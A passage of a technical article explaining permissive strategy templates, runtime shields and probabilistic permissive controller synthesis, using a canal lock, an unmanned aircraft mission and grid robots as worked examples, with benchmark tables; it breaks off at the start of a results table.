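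If d is even, visits to d help the controller. The algorithm sets aside the area from which the controller can force a visit to d, and solves the smaller map that remains. If the environment wins nowhere on the smaller map, the controller wins everywhere on the whole map. The template then consists of the rules for the smaller map plus live-groups that lead towards d within the area set aside. A play that follows the template either keeps returning to that area, and so to d, or eventually stays on the smaller map, where the rules ensure that the controller wins. If the environment does win somewhere on the smaller map, the algorithm removes every situation from which the environment can force the play there, and solves the rest from scratch.

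If d is odd, the algorithm sets aside the area from which the environment can force a visit to d. If the controller wins nowhere on the remaining map, it wins nowhere on the whole map. Otherwise, let W be the part where it wins. Controller moves out of W become co-live, so a play may leave W only finitely often. New live-groups lead the play towards W from wherever the controller can force a visit to W. The algorithm then solves whatever is left.

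For the lock, this gives the same template as before. In an example by Anand and colleagues with eight situations and numbers up to 6, the rules are one co-live move and four single-move live-groups. The running time is of order $n^{d+O(1)}$, the same as for Zielonka's algorithm, so in the worst case a template takes no longer to compute than a single strategy.

### From a template to a controller

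A template is useless if its rules leave no move to make. Anand and colleagues call a template conflict-free if every situation has a move that is neither unsafe nor co-live, and if every live-group with moves from a situation has at least one such move there. All the algorithms above produce conflict-free templates.

An engineer who needs one definite controller can then get it in time proportional to the number of moves. The method removes all unsafe and co-live moves, and the controller cycles through the remaining moves in each situation. At the lock, whenever both gates are closed, it rotates between waiting, opening the upstream gate and opening the downstream gate. Unlike the one-move-per-situation controller, it also opens the upstream gate, although the specification doesn't require this.

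### What a template asks of an operator

A control panel can enforce the rule on unsafe moves by disabling a button, but it can't enforce the other rules this way, because no finite delay violates a live-group's requirement and no finite number of uses violates the limit on a co-live move. The liveness guarantee therefore depends on the assumption that the operator does not put off the required move forever.

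A designer can remove this assumption by having the software make the move itself once the keeper has passed over "open downstream" a certain number of times. Any finite number works, and it may change from day to day, so the waterways authority could choose it based on boat traffic. With the counter of Bernet and colleagues, changing the limit requires recomputing the thresholds. MPI-SWS, the Max Planck institute where the method was developed, lists the shielding of AI systems among the method's later applications on its project page, *Permissive Strategy Templates (PeSTels)*. Shielding corrects moves in a related way.

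Templates also help when the machinery can't make a move that the operator wants. If a move fails permanently, the algorithm adds it to the unsafe moves and checks for conflicts. If it finds none, the rest of the template still works and doesn't need to be recomputed. If a move fails only now and then, the controller can use other moves until it works again, as long as the play keeps reaching the situation at times when the move works. For example, a lock whose downstream motor fails on some days can still meet its liveness requirement, because the keeper can wait or use the upstream gate until the motor works again.

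Anand and colleagues tested permanent failures on more than 200 parity games from SYNTCOMP, an annual competition for synthesis tools. Most of the games had no conflict even when 30 per cent of the moves, chosen at random, had failed. Where conflicts occurred, they affected very few situations. An engineer could use the list of those situations to decide which motors need a backup.

### Adding goals one at a time

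Designers often discover a requirement late, as they did with the missing traffic light rule at the Algera complex. To combine two templates, the algorithm puts their unsafe moves, co-live moves and live-groups together and checks for conflicts. If it finds none, every strategy that follows the combined template meets both goals.

Suppose the designer of the toy lock also requires the upstream gate to open again and again. The template for this requirement has one live-group, "open upstream" from "both closed". Under the combined template, the keeper must not put off opening either gate forever, but can choose the order. A keeper who sees a second barge coming from upstream can reopen the upstream gate for it, which the alternating controller with one bit of memory did not allow.

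If the templates conflict, the algorithm gives the conflicting situations the highest odd number in every goal, so the play must eventually leave them for good. It then recomputes the templates. For k goals with numbers up to 2d + 1, the whole procedure takes time of order $k\,n^{2d+3}$.

Anand and colleagues compared their tool, PeSTel, with GenZiel. GenZiel extends Zielonka's algorithm to handle several parity goals at once, and it always finds the full winning region. Benchmark A has 200 games converted from SYNTCOMP, and benchmark B has more than 1,400 SYNTCOMP games with randomly generated extra goals.

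| Test | PeSTel, mean time | GenZiel, mean time | Games where PeSTel was faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark A, all goals at once | 343 ms | 64 ms | 74% |
| Benchmark B, all goals at once | 60 ms | 47 ms | 93% |
| Benchmark B, goals added one by one | 91 ms | 208 ms | 97% |

PeSTel is slower than GenZiel on average when all the goals come at once, even though it is faster in most individual comparisons. Games where no situation is winning for all the goals together slow it down, because it solves most of the goals separately before detecting this, whereas GenZiel detects it quickly. When goals arrive one by one, PeSTel keeps its earlier templates, while GenZiel starts again each time. PeSTel exceeded the ten-second limit once on benchmark B with all goals at once and twice with goals added one by one, while GenZiel never did.

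### Winning strategies that templates miss

PeSTel found the full winning region in every benchmark game it finished, but its method does not guarantee this, because a template leaves out some winning strategies. Anand and colleagues give an example with three situations, a, b and d, in which the play must visit d again and again. From a, the controller can go to d or b. From b, the environment chooses between d and a. From d, the play returns to a. The template's only live-group contains the move from a to d.

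A controller could also go to b first. If the environment then moves to d, the controller tries b again next time. If the environment sends the play back to a, the controller goes straight to d. This strategy always wins, but if the environment moves to d every time, the controller never makes the move that the live-group requires. Similarly, someone might ask a colleague to do a recurring job and step in only when the colleague hasn't done it. The job always gets done, but the template would require this person to do it themselves again and again. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck explain in *Strategy Templates* (2024) that templates can miss strategies like this, which use memory to take advantage of an environment that unexpectedly helps. This matters when the environment includes people, because they help more often than hydraulic systems do.

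Omissions like this can make a combined goal look impossible. The following lock example is close to another of their 2023 examples. Suppose the first goal is that from some point on the upstream gate stays shut, and the second is that the lock either eventually stays with both gates closed or opens the upstream gate again and again. (The numbers for the second goal are 2 for "upstream open", 0 for "both closed" and 1 for everything else.) A keeper can meet both goals by closing both gates and keeping them closed.

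The algorithm doesn't find this solution. For the first goal, it makes "open upstream" co-live. For the second, it puts the same move in a live-group, because the controller can force visits to a 2 from everywhere, so the template leaves out the option of coming to rest. The two rules conflict at "both closed", so the algorithm requires the play to leave that situation permanently. No play at the lock can do that, so the algorithm reports that there is no winning situation, although both goals can be met from all four situations in the winning region.

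Any template it does return is still sound, so the operator never gets a false guarantee. But a designer who reads "no solution" as proof that two requirements contradict each other may drop one needlessly. Anand and colleagues credit Klein, Baier and Klüppelholz with more complicated templates that capture every winning strategy for a single goal. These take longer to compute, and combining them for several goals discards solutions that the simpler templates keep. No implementation was available for comparison.

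### Choices that depend on a budget

Some requirements concern quantities, such as the charge in a battery. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Strategy Templates*, give each move e a number w(e), the energy that it adds or uses, and require that the total never falls below zero. Their template attaches to each move the lowest energy level at which it is safe, and the operator may choose any move whose level the battery has reached. For a move e that leads to a situation v, the level is

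$$a(e) = \max\big(0,\; b(v) - w(e)\big),$$

where b(v) is the lowest level among the moves out of v if the controller moves there, and the highest if the environment does. The algorithm starts with every level at zero and applies the formula until nothing changes. A level that rises above the number of situations multiplied by the largest single gain or loss becomes infinite, which means that the move is never safe.

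Suppose the toy lock runs on a solar battery. Each wait adds one unit of energy, opening a gate uses two, and starting to close it uses one. Waiting is always safe, but opening either gate requires three units, because the lock must have enough energy left to close it. A display could show the keeper exactly which buttons are safe to press at the current charge.

The energy requirement becomes a safety objective once the map records the battery level, so this template is maximally permissive and needs no assumption about the human.

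The same calculation works for a requirement that the long-run average of the gains and losses is at least zero. The template then includes every winning strategy with finite memory. It misses some winning strategies with unlimited memory, in which the total shortfall grows so slowly that the average still tends to zero, but eventually exceeds any fixed starting budget. Taken alone, the limit on the robotic lawnmower's average time per action is such a requirement. A template for it would let the gardener risk fast mowing as long as the budget could absorb a visit from the cat.

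Energy and liveness are harder to combine. A strategy that meets both an average requirement and a general parity objective may need unlimited memory, so Anand and colleagues keep unsafe and co-live moves in their mixed templates but leave out live-groups. In the battery-powered lock example, the only way for a template without live-groups to ensure that the downstream gate keeps opening is to make "wait" unsafe or co-live, which rules out endless waiting. But each use of a gate drains three units and only waiting recharges the battery, so the lock would eventually run out of energy. No mixed template can describe the obvious solution, which is to wait three times, open and close the downstream gate, and repeat.

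The team tested the mixed templates on 245 game graphs, adding five goals of the form "from some point on, avoid these situations" one at a time. On the most complex graphs, their tool was around 10,000 times faster than a standard algorithm that restarts for each goal, though it could be slower on simple ones. In a separate test of completeness, they chose the situations to avoid at random. The tool missed part of the winning region in 10 of the 245 games when it had to avoid a quarter of the situations, in 30 when it had to avoid half, and in 28 for three quarters.

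### Choosing at the same moment

In the toy lock example, only one side moves at a time. When a robot helps a person empty a dishwasher, both move at once and neither knows what the other is about to do. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier and colleagues, 2026) extends templates to games with simultaneous moves.

In one example, two robots move around a small grid, and the first has to reach a green cell alone. At each step, both choose at the same moment whether to go clockwise or anticlockwise. If the first robot chooses predictably, the second can follow it or block it forever. The first robot therefore has to choose at random, giving both directions a positive probability, and it then succeeds with probability 1.

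Random choice changes what it means not to put off a move for ever. Imagine a keeper who opens the gate with probability 1/2 on the first occasion, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third, and so on. The keeper always has some chance of opening it, but the chance of never opening it at all is about 29 per cent. If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the keeper opens the gate infinitely often with probability 1. The difference is that the first series has a finite sum and the second does not. The new templates use this as their rule. Let $p_i$ be the smallest probability that the strategy gives, on the i-th visit to a live-group's situations, to any of the sets of moves that the group requires there. Let $q_i$ be the total probability of the co-live moves on the i-th visit to a given situation. If the visits go on for ever, the template requires

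$$\sum_i p_i = \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_i q_i < \infty.$$

Conflicts were more common here than in the turn-based tests. These tests used four games with at least 20 situations each and added random goals of various sizes. Adding one "again and again" goal to another led to a conflict in up to 36 per cent of the samples. Conflicts were more common with more goals, and with goals of the form "from some point on, stay in this set".

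The remaining freedom can make a controller faster. In simulations of the robot example, with 10,000 runs per setting, the first robot tracked how often the other went clockwise and shifted its own probabilities towards the direction more likely to succeed, while still following the template. A robot that always chose with equal probabilities generally needed three steps to reach a green cell alone, and the adaptive robot often needed noticeably fewer. The other robot kept the same probabilities throughout each run, but a person might notice the shift and change their behaviour.

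## Correcting a choice after it has been made

A shield between the operator and the machine can replace an unsafe move when it arrives. This helps when disabling the buttons for unsafe commands is not enough, either because a command can still go wrong on its way to the machine or because the operator gives only a general instruction and software works out the individual moves.

Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues (2017), in *Shield synthesis*, describe both arrangements. A preemptive shield acts before the operator chooses and offers only safe moves. A correcting shield lets the operator propose anything, and passes on either the proposed move or a safe replacement. Suppose a keeper tries to start the downstream gate while the upstream gate is still closing. With a preemptive shield, the button is dead. With a correcting shield, the keeper can press it, but the machinery receives "let it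 finish" instead. (Machine-learning researchers use "pre-shielding" and "post-shielding" for a different distinction, whether the shield already works while a program is learning or only afterwards.)

### Two conditions on a shield

Both kinds follow from the list of permitted moves that the deletion algorithm computes. Let W be the winning region, and let P(s) be the moves from situation s after which the play stays in W whatever the environment does. A preemptive shield offers the operator P(s). A correcting shield that receives the proposal a returns

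$$\mathrm{Shield}(s,a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a \in P(s), \\ \text{some } a' \in P(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A shield is sound if every play that starts in W meets the safety objective, no matter who proposes the moves or how. It has minimal interference if it changes a proposed move only when the environment could respond to that move by taking the play out of W.

The formula satisfies both conditions. The machine makes only permitted moves, so the play never leaves W. The shield changes a proposal only if it is not in P(s), which means that the environment could respond by taking the play out of W.

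The converse also holds. A shield that changed a permitted move would interfere needlessly, and one that let through a move not on the list would lose the guarantee, because the list is maximally permissive. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues prove a version of this in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025), so two minimally interfering shields can differ only in the replacements they choose. The paper's definition measures interference against the set of situations where the shield works, rather than against W. Read literally, it would also accept a lock shield that works only in "both closed" and turns every command into "wait". To rule that out, the definition must measure interference against the whole winning region.

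For limits on speed or acceleration, the same formula works if s stands for the run of recent situations that Cano and colleagues use.

Neither condition refers to the operator, who may be tired, mistaken or malicious, so the synthesis doesn't need a model of the operator. It also covers only the few critical requirements. Könighofer and colleagues see this as the main practical advantage of shields over synthesising or verifying a whole system.

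### Choosing the replacement

In the toy lock, the only unsafe command has only one possible replacement. Usually an unsafe command has several, and a safe replacement can still be a bad one. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with traffic lights at a crossroads. The lights must never be green for both roads at once, and both must be red for at least one step before green switches from one road to the other. A faulty controller breaks the first rule in step 2, and two shields correct it differently.

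| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Both red | Both green | First green | First green | Both red |
| Shield A | Both red | Second green | Both red | First green | Both red |
| Shield B | Both red | Both red | First green | First green | Both red |

Shield A gives the green light to the second road, so it also has to block the next command, which would give green to the first. Shield B turns both lights red and can pass on every later command. Each intervention is necessary when it happens, so both shields have minimal interference in the sense defined above, even though shield A's first intervention makes its second necessary.

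A shield can't determine which commands will come next, so it can't always choose the replacement that will turn out best. Corsi and colleagues choose the permitted command that is numerically closest to the proposed one, such as the nearest speed and steering rate. They note that this gives no long-term guarantee and that choosing the best replacement is still an open problem.

### Getting back in step

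After a correction, the machine is not where the proposed command would have taken it. Later commands may need correcting too if they were chosen on the assumption that the original was carried out. The shield is then in a recovery phase, which ends when it can pass on commands unchanged again.

To keep this phase short, Könighofer and colleagues have the shield track every situation that a correct command could have led to. Suppose the first road has a green light and the controller sends "both green". The correct command could have been "first green" or "both red", so the shield keeps both possibilities. If the next command is allowed from only one of them, the shield drops the other. If it is allowed from neither, the shield counts a second violation and widens the set again.

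The synthesis then treats recovery as a game in which every recovery phase must end. A strategy that wins this game also ends each recovery in the smallest number of steps that can be guaranteed. If that number never exceeds k, the shield is k-stabilising, and Shield B has k = 1.

Tracking sets of situations takes a lot of computation, because n situations have 2ⁿ possible sets. The shield can therefore also be built in a fail-safe mode. If a second violation occurs during recovery, a fail-safe shield keeps enforcing safety but no longer tries to follow the commands closely. For one requirement with 14 situations, this cut the synthesis time from 168 to 5.4 seconds and the resulting circuit from 49,840 to 2,901 logic gates. For a controller that shares out access to a computer bus, the savings were too small to justify losing the ability to recover. A person who makes two mistakes in quick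 succession would presumably also want the shield to start following their commands again eventually.

### An operator of an unmanned aircraft

*Synthesis of Admissible Shields*, by Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues (2016), uses a shield to correct the choices of a human operator who flies an unmanned aircraft on a surveillance mission over a map with 15 waypoints. The operator may give any high-level command, such as to watch a place and stay there. A planning program turns the command into a series of waypoints, and the shield checks each waypoint before the autopilot receives it.

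The shield enforces six requirements:

1. The aircraft may fly only between directly connected waypoints.
2. It may not stay where radio contact is poor.
3. It must leave a restricted zone within two steps.
4. It may not visit places on an adversary's path more than once in any three steps.
5. If a ground sensor reports a target, it must visit a suitable waypoint within seven steps.
6. When the battery is low, it must reach the landing site within ten steps.

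The deadlines turn the last two from liveness requirements into safety requirements.

Humphrey and colleagues list several ways an unsafe waypoint can arise. The operator may be overloaded or tired, or may misunderstand how the planner will carry out a command. The planner may have a bug, or may ignore the requirements by design. A waypoint may also be corrupted when it is converted between file formats or sent over the radio link. A correcting shield next to the autopilot catches errors that arise after the operator has chosen, which a preemptive shield in front of the operator would miss.

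In the case study, a single correction can have lasting effects. The operator orders the aircraft to watch waypoint 12, which lies in the restricted zone. The aircraft flies there via waypoint 11, and the planner then issues a command to stay. By now the aircraft has to leave the zone, so the shield sends it to waypoint 15, but the planner still records it at 12. When the operator asks for 13, the planner sends 13 as the next waypoint. No direct connection leads there from 15, so the shield sends the aircraft to 14 on the way. If the operator then asks for 12 again, the shield has to send the aircraft back to 15. If the operator kept alternating between these two commands, the mismatch between the aircraft's actual position and the planner's record would continue indefinitely.

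No k-stabilising shield exists for this mission, because recovery can't be guaranteed within any fixed number of steps. But the operator isn't trying to defeat the shield. If the aircraft is at 14 and the operator asks it to stay at 13, it reaches 13 in one step.

A shield is admissible if no other way of correcting dominates its own. One way dominates another if its recovery never takes more steps, whatever the later commands and sensor readings, and takes fewer for at least one sequence of them. Where recovery can be guaranteed, an admissible shield therefore recovers within the smallest guaranteed number of steps. Where it cannot, the shield picks a correction from which some future behaviour of the operator leads to the quickest recovery.

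The algorithm first finds the situations from which the shield can force recovery, and fixes a strategy for them. For all other situations, it solves the game again as if the shield could also choose the operator's commands. The aircraft meets the six requirements whatever the operator does, and only the return to following commands can depend on the operator's cooperation.

For maps with 8 waypoints, synthesis took between 0.5 and 17 seconds, and the shields could recover in three or four steps with the operator's help. For the original map, synthesis took between 12 seconds and 11.5 minutes, and recovery took five to seven steps. Synthesis for a doubled map with 31 waypoints took two to four minutes, but only with the first four requirements. None of the reported timings covers all six requirements together.

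### A menu with reasons

In their 2017 paper, Könighofer and colleagues return to the same mission with a preemptive shield. The operator now picks each waypoint directly from a list. In their flight-simulator example, the aircraft is at waypoint 11 in the restricted zone. It could go to 3, 10 or 12, or stay where it is. After two steps in the zone, the shield disables 11 and 12 as well, because the aircraft has to leave.

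A preemptive shield has no recovery phase. The aircraft always does what the operator has just chosen, so the shield doesn't need to track what they might have meant. It therefore takes much less computation to produce for the same map.

| Requirements | Correcting shield | Preemptive shield |
|---|---|---|
| Connected waypoints only | 12 s | 0.01 s |
| Also radio contact, restricted zone and adversary | 28 s | 0.92 s |
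| Connected waypoints, first sensor, radio contact and restricted zone | 307 s | 12.48 s |
| Connected waypoints and low battery | 690 s | 1.6 s |

The team ran the second set of tests on a faster computer, but this can't explain a more than 400-fold difference in the last row. The times for the preemptive shield even include preparing explanations.

These explanations tell the operator why a waypoint is missing from the list. The software looks for an unsafe core, a smallest set of requirements that is enough by itself to make the move unsafe. For waypoints 11 and 12 in the example, the rule about the restricted zone is enough. The software can then show how events could force a violation after the forbidden move. Ideally, it shows a single sequence of events that leads to a violation whatever the operator does next. Such a sequence doesn't always exist, because the events that cause the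 violation may have to depend on the operator's responses. In that case, the software shows a graph of the possible continuations, which can be much harder to read.

The two papers show that such shields can be built for a realistic mission. Neither reports a trial with operators, so they do not show whether an operator understands these explanations or can keep track of an aircraft that a correcting shield has diverted.

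### Corrections that prevent progress

A correcting shield can also break a liveness requirement that the operator would have met. Könighofer and colleagues consider an arbiter that has to grant each of two resources again and again. When a request comes in, a safety rule allows it to grant only one of them. The faulty arbiter grants both at every request, and the shield allows only the second grant each time, so the first resource is never granted. Similarly, a shield that always resolves a keeper's ambiguous command in favour of one gate could keep the other gate shut forever.

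A liveness-preserving shield must ensure that if the operator's original commands meet all the liveness requirements, the corrected commands do too. This rules out replacements that always favour one resource. The shield does not guarantee liveness if the original commands fail the requirements, so the guarantee depends on assuming that the operator would meet them without correction.

A shield that interferes minimally has to wait until an intervention is necessary, and for a liveness requirement that moment never comes. A shield that enforces progress therefore has to interfere before it strictly needs to, and its designer has to decide how early and how strongly.

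### Adding pressure gradually

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) makes this a setting that someone can change while the system runs. STARs (strategy-template-based adaptive runtime shields) use the unsafe moves, co-live moves and live-groups in the previous section's templates. They shield a policy, a program that gives each available move a probability, usually after learning which moves earn the most reward.

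The shield keeps a record of neglected obligations. For each live-group H, a counter $c_H$ gives the number of times the play has passed through one of the group's situations since it last made a move from the group. For each co-live move a, a counter $c_a$ gives the number of times the play has made that move. If the policy gives move a the probability μ(a), the shield changes it to

$$\mu''(a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a \text{ is unsafe}, \\ \mu(a) - \gamma\, c_a & \text{if } a \text{ is co-live}, \\ \mu(a) + \gamma\, c_H & \text{if } a \text{ belongs to the live-group } H, \\ \mu(a) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

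The enforcement parameter γ sets how fast the pressure grows. The shield next replaces negative values with zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. It then removes every move whose probability is no higher than a small threshold θ, rescales again, and draws the next move at random from the resulting distribution.

Suppose a policy for the toy lock waits with probability 0.7 when both gates are closed, opens the upstream gate with probability 0.2 and opens the downstream gate with probability 0.1. The template forbids a play that puts off "open downstream" forever. Let γ be 0.1 and θ be 0.05. After ten neglected occasions, the three values are 0.7, 0.2 and 1.1, which give probabilities of 35, 10 and 55 per cent. After 30, the policy can no longer open the upstream gate. After 130, it can no longer wait either, so it must open the downstream gate. With γ = 1, this happens after only 13.

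Every play under the shield follows the template because unsafe moves have probability zero, a co-live move drops to probability zero after slightly more than 1/γ uses, and all the alternatives to a live-group fall below the threshold if the policy goes long enough without using it. A play that starts in the winning region therefore meets the specification. Depending on the kind of template the designer computes, this guarantee holds either for every behaviour of the surroundings or with probability 1 when they behave randomly.

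### Staying close to the original policy

The usual definition of minimal interference doesn't fit a shield that acts early, so Anand and colleagues prove instead that the shield's effect can be made as small as the designer likes. For any number of steps and any tolerance ε > 0, if γ and θ are small enough, every sequence of that length that could still lead to success loses less than ε in probability.

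They derive a similar result for rewards. Let σ be the original policy and σ′ the shielded one. Under certain conditions, for every ε > 0 there are values of γ and θ such that

$$\mathrm{Reward}(\sigma') > \mathrm{Reward}(\sigma) - \varepsilon.$$

If later rewards are discounted, the only condition is that every situation is winning. The proof cuts the play off after enough steps that the remaining rewards total less than ε/2, then makes γ so small that the shield hardly changes anything before that point.

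Long-run average rewards need a stronger condition, because the shield never stops interfering. If the requirement is to visit certain situations again and again, every situation must also be reachable from every other. Otherwise, a single move forced by the shield could permanently cut a robot off from its best source of reward. For general parity objectives, the controller must also be able to get from every situation with an odd number to one with a higher even number.

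With a small γ, the required visits still recur forever, but they may be too rare to be useful. For a template with only live-groups, the counter can rise to about (1/θ − 1)/γ before the shield leaves no alternative. With θ = 0.05, this is 190 neglected occasions for γ = 0.1 and 19,000 for γ = 0.001.

Anand and colleagues also point out that, under the condition for average rewards, a policy that gives every move some chance meets the requirement with probability 1 even without a shield, because random movement alone produces the required visits. Here the shield mainly makes those visits more frequent.

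### Robots on a grid

The experiments measured this trade-off in FactoryBot, a simulated robot on a grid with walls. Anand and colleagues trained a policy to maximise average reward on each of 383 random grids, which ranged from 5 × 5 to 13 × 13 cells. The shield then had to make the robot visit a target region repeatedly. The region was far from the rewards in 189 grids and close to them in 194. Each test lasted 100,000 steps.

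For comparison, the team also made the policies slightly more random without guiding them towards the target. At similar levels of reward, the robots with STARs visited the target far more often. The more random robots rarely visited it at any setting, because they reached it only by accident. With STARs, a higher γ brought more visits and less reward, and the trade-off was steeper when the target was far away. The team couldn't compare STARs directly with the closest earlier shields, because the software for those shields was not accessible.

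In another test, a simulated lunar lander had learned to touch down safely, but not necessarily on its landing pad. A safety shield could only prevent crashes, but STARs guided the lander to the pad.

FactoryBot users can change γ, put up walls and add targets through a graphical interface while the robot is running, but the shield doesn't correct users' moves. For example, a user could leave the robot to collect rewards most of the time, and raise γ when its battery runs low and it needs to reach a charger.

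### If a person supplied the moves

Anand and colleagues tested STARs only on learned policies, not on people. A person at a control panel presses one button and doesn't supply probabilities. If the software gave the chosen button probability 1, an unsafe choice would leave no move after the first step of the calculation. For policies, the paper solves this by giving all other moves a tiny probability beforehand.

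Overriding a harmless choice would be a bigger problem. If the keeper of the toy lock always pressed "wait", again with γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.05, the shield would open the downstream gate instead with a probability of 9 per cent after one wait and 50 per cent after ten. It would accept ten waits in a row with a probability of only about 3 per cent. The keeper would see the same button sometimes work and sometimes open a gate, for no visible reason. For a person, it would probably be better to show the counter and open the gate after a fixed number of waits, as in the scheme described earlier.

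Alternatively, a designer could estimate the probabilities from the keeper's past choices. The guarantee that the downstream gate keeps opening would hold even if the estimate were poor, because the counter eventually rules out everything else. The result about rewards would be less secure, because γ is chosen to suit a fixed policy, and a keeper who notices the interventions may start to behave differently. The keeper might press "wait" more often to keep the gate shut, or might trust the shield and stop thinking about the downstream gate. The theorem would then compare the shielded lock with the keeper's old policy instead of the current one.

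### Requirements that change along the way

When a user adds a wall in FactoryBot, the specification changes while the robot is moving. STARs handle this by combining templates, and their guarantee continues to hold only if the robot is in the winning region for the combined requirements at that moment. Corsi and colleagues study the same problem for safety requirements alone, with a robot that discovers obstacles as it drives. Its sensors cover only a small square around it, so the set of places to avoid changes at every step.

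If the square has 400 cells and each may contain an obstacle, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible specifications, far too many to prepare a shield for each. Computing a new shield at every step is possible but slow. With a dynamic shield, the software computes the permitted moves for each possible obstacle separately before the robot starts. When the robot sees several obstacles, the software keeps only the moves permitted for all of them.

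This may leave a situation without any moves. Suppose one obstacle allows the robot to turn only left at some point, and another allows it to turn only right. No move is then safe from both. The software therefore runs the deletion algorithm again on the remaining moves. The result is the maximally permissive strategy for all the obstacles together, and the algorithm runs faster because it can ignore moves excluded in the first stage. The robot's positions and speeds vary continuously, so the software approximates them with a grid, and the result is maximally permissive only for that grid.

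Preparation took about 3 minutes on the coarsest of three grids and 19 minutes on the finest. In tests with a learned controller on 70 random navigation tasks, updating a shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, up to five times faster than computing it from scratch. That may still be too slow for a fast robot, since the model advances in steps of a tenth of a second.

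A new obstacle can also come into view too late for the robot to avoid it. To prevent this, the shield treats everything beyond the edge of the visible square as an obstacle, and allows only moves that leave the robot able to stay inside the square forever. If the new shield for the next view has no safe move from the robot's position, the old shield stays in force until a new one can take over. This keeps the robot safe as long as the obstacles don't move. If a person were driving, the shield would block any command after which the robot might leave the visible square before it could turn back, even if the ground beyond was clear.

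In some simulations, the robot always had a safe move but made no progress towards its destination. Corsi and colleagues call this a known problem of shielding and leave it for future work.

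## Guarantees stated as probabilities

The methods described so far forbid a move if it could lead to a violation, however unlikely. In the toy lock, this rules out starting the downstream gate early. If engineers have measured how often an early start goes wrong, they can instead require the chance of failure to stay below a limit such as 5 per cent. The operator can then take some risks, but whether one risky move is acceptable depends on which others the operator is allowed to make.

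### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is a game graph in which chance replaces the opponent. In a situation s, the controller or the operator picks a move a, and the next situation is t with a known probability P(s, a, t). This probability depends only on s and a, not on how the play reached s. Once a strategy fixes the moves, or the probability of picking each one, only chance remains, and software can calculate the probability of any outcome. A stochastic game also has an opponent whose behaviour has no known probabilities, so a guarantee must hold whatever the opponent does.

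In one shift, the keeper takes two boats down. For each boat, the keeper can let the upstream gate finish closing, which is safe, or save time by starting the downstream gate early. Suppose that in 3 per cent of early starts, the downstream gate opens before the upstream gate has closed. This rate would be unacceptable in practice, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. The specification allows at most a 5 per cent chance that both gates are open together at any point in the shift.

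A control panel that permits an early start only for the first boat keeps the risk to 3 per cent, and so does one that permits it only for the second boat. But if the panel permits both, the keeper may use both, and the risk is

$$1 - 0.97^2 = 0.0591,$$

or 5.9 per cent, which is over the limit. Unlike with a safety objective, there is no largest list of permitted moves here, because merging two acceptable lists can break the limit.

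Checking the risk at each decision doesn't solve the problem. If the first early start goes well, the second again carries a risk of only 3 per cent, so a panel that checked only the risk ahead would permit it. On a longer shift, it would permit every early start, and by the 23rd an accident would more likely than not have happened. If the lock ran forever and the keeper kept starting early, an accident would be certain. A limit on the total chance of failure therefore suits a task that ends, such as a shift or a mission.

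A panel with memory can do better. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (2015) describes a similar conflict, in which two risky choices together lead to a bad situation with probability 0.36, above the limit of 0.3. It suggests using finite memory to avoid the combination. At the lock, the panel could permit an early start for the second boat only if the keeper didn't use one for the first. The keeper could then use one early start, for either boat.

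The panel could also track the remaining risk. The shift starts with an allowance of 5 per cent. If the keeper starts early once and nothing goes wrong, the new allowance r satisfies 0.03 + 0.97r = 0.05, so r is about 2.06 per cent. This is too little for another early start but enough for a move with a 2 per cent risk.

*Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) attaches a number to each situation in a similar way. The operator may choose moves in any way that does not increase this number on average, so the choice is free wherever no move increases it. Setting every number to 1 would make every choice free but guarantee nothing, so the designer has to trade freedom against the strength of the guarantee.

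### Deciding which moves to block

Since there is no largest list, someone has to decide which choices matter most. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) describes a method based on multi-strategies, which give a set of permitted moves for each situation. A multi-strategy is sound if every way of choosing among the permitted moves meets the requirement, whatever the environment does. The designer sets a penalty for blocking each move, and the software looks for the sound multi-strategy with the lowest total penalty. If the second boat at the lock usually comes at a busy time, the designer can set a higher penalty for blocking its early start, and the software will block the first boat's early start instead.

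A static penalty adds up the penalties of all blocked moves on the map. A dynamic penalty is the worst-case expected total along a play, so blocking a move in a situation that rarely comes up adds little to it.

In a small example, a robot moves between four locations, and a second robot may get in its way when it goes east. The robot must reach its destination in at most 5 moves on average. Going south and then east takes 3.5 moves on average, and going east and then south takes 5. The best multi-strategy leaves both routes open and blocks only the move back north. If the limit is raised to an average of 16 moves, the best multi-strategy blocks nothing.

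To find the best multi-strategy, Dräger and colleagues use mixed-integer linear programming, a standard form of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. The variable $y_{s,a}$ is 1 if the multi-strategy permits move a in situation s, and 0 if it blocks it. The variable $x_s$ is a lower bound on the chance of success from s, which is 1 in goal situations and 0 in forbidden ones. Let ψ(s, a) be the penalty for blocking a, and let p be the required chance of success from the starting situation $s_0$. Apart from some technical details, the static problem is then

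$$\text{minimise} \quad \sum_{s,a} \psi(s,a)\,(1 - y_{s,a})$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad x_{s_0} \ge p, \qquad \sum_a y_{s,a} \ge 1, \qquad x_s \le \sum_t P(s,a,t)\,x_t + (1 - y_{s,a}).$$

The second condition ensures that the operator always has a move. The third applies to every move and keeps $x_s$ at most the value of the worst permitted move. If a move is blocked, $y_{s,a}$ is 0 and the extra 1 on the right makes the condition hold automatically, so the move has no effect on $x_s$. The environment's moves can't be blocked, so their conditions don't include the extra term. Further conditions stop the solver from counting a play that loops forever as a success.

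At the lock, p is 0.95. With both early starts permitted, $x_{s_0}$ can be at most 0.9409, so the solver has to block one of them.

This is much harder than finding one good strategy for a Markov decision process, which takes polynomial time. Dräger and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no algorithm that is fast in every case. Their proof translates the knapsack problem, which is to pack items with a high enough total value without exceeding a weight limit, into this one. Each packed item becomes a blocked move. The item's weight is the penalty for blocking the move, and its value is the improvement that blocking brings.

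In practice, the solver coped with models of up to about 100,000 situations. These are the times for the largest version of five case studies, using the solver Gurobi:

| Case study | Situations | One strategy | Best multi-strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
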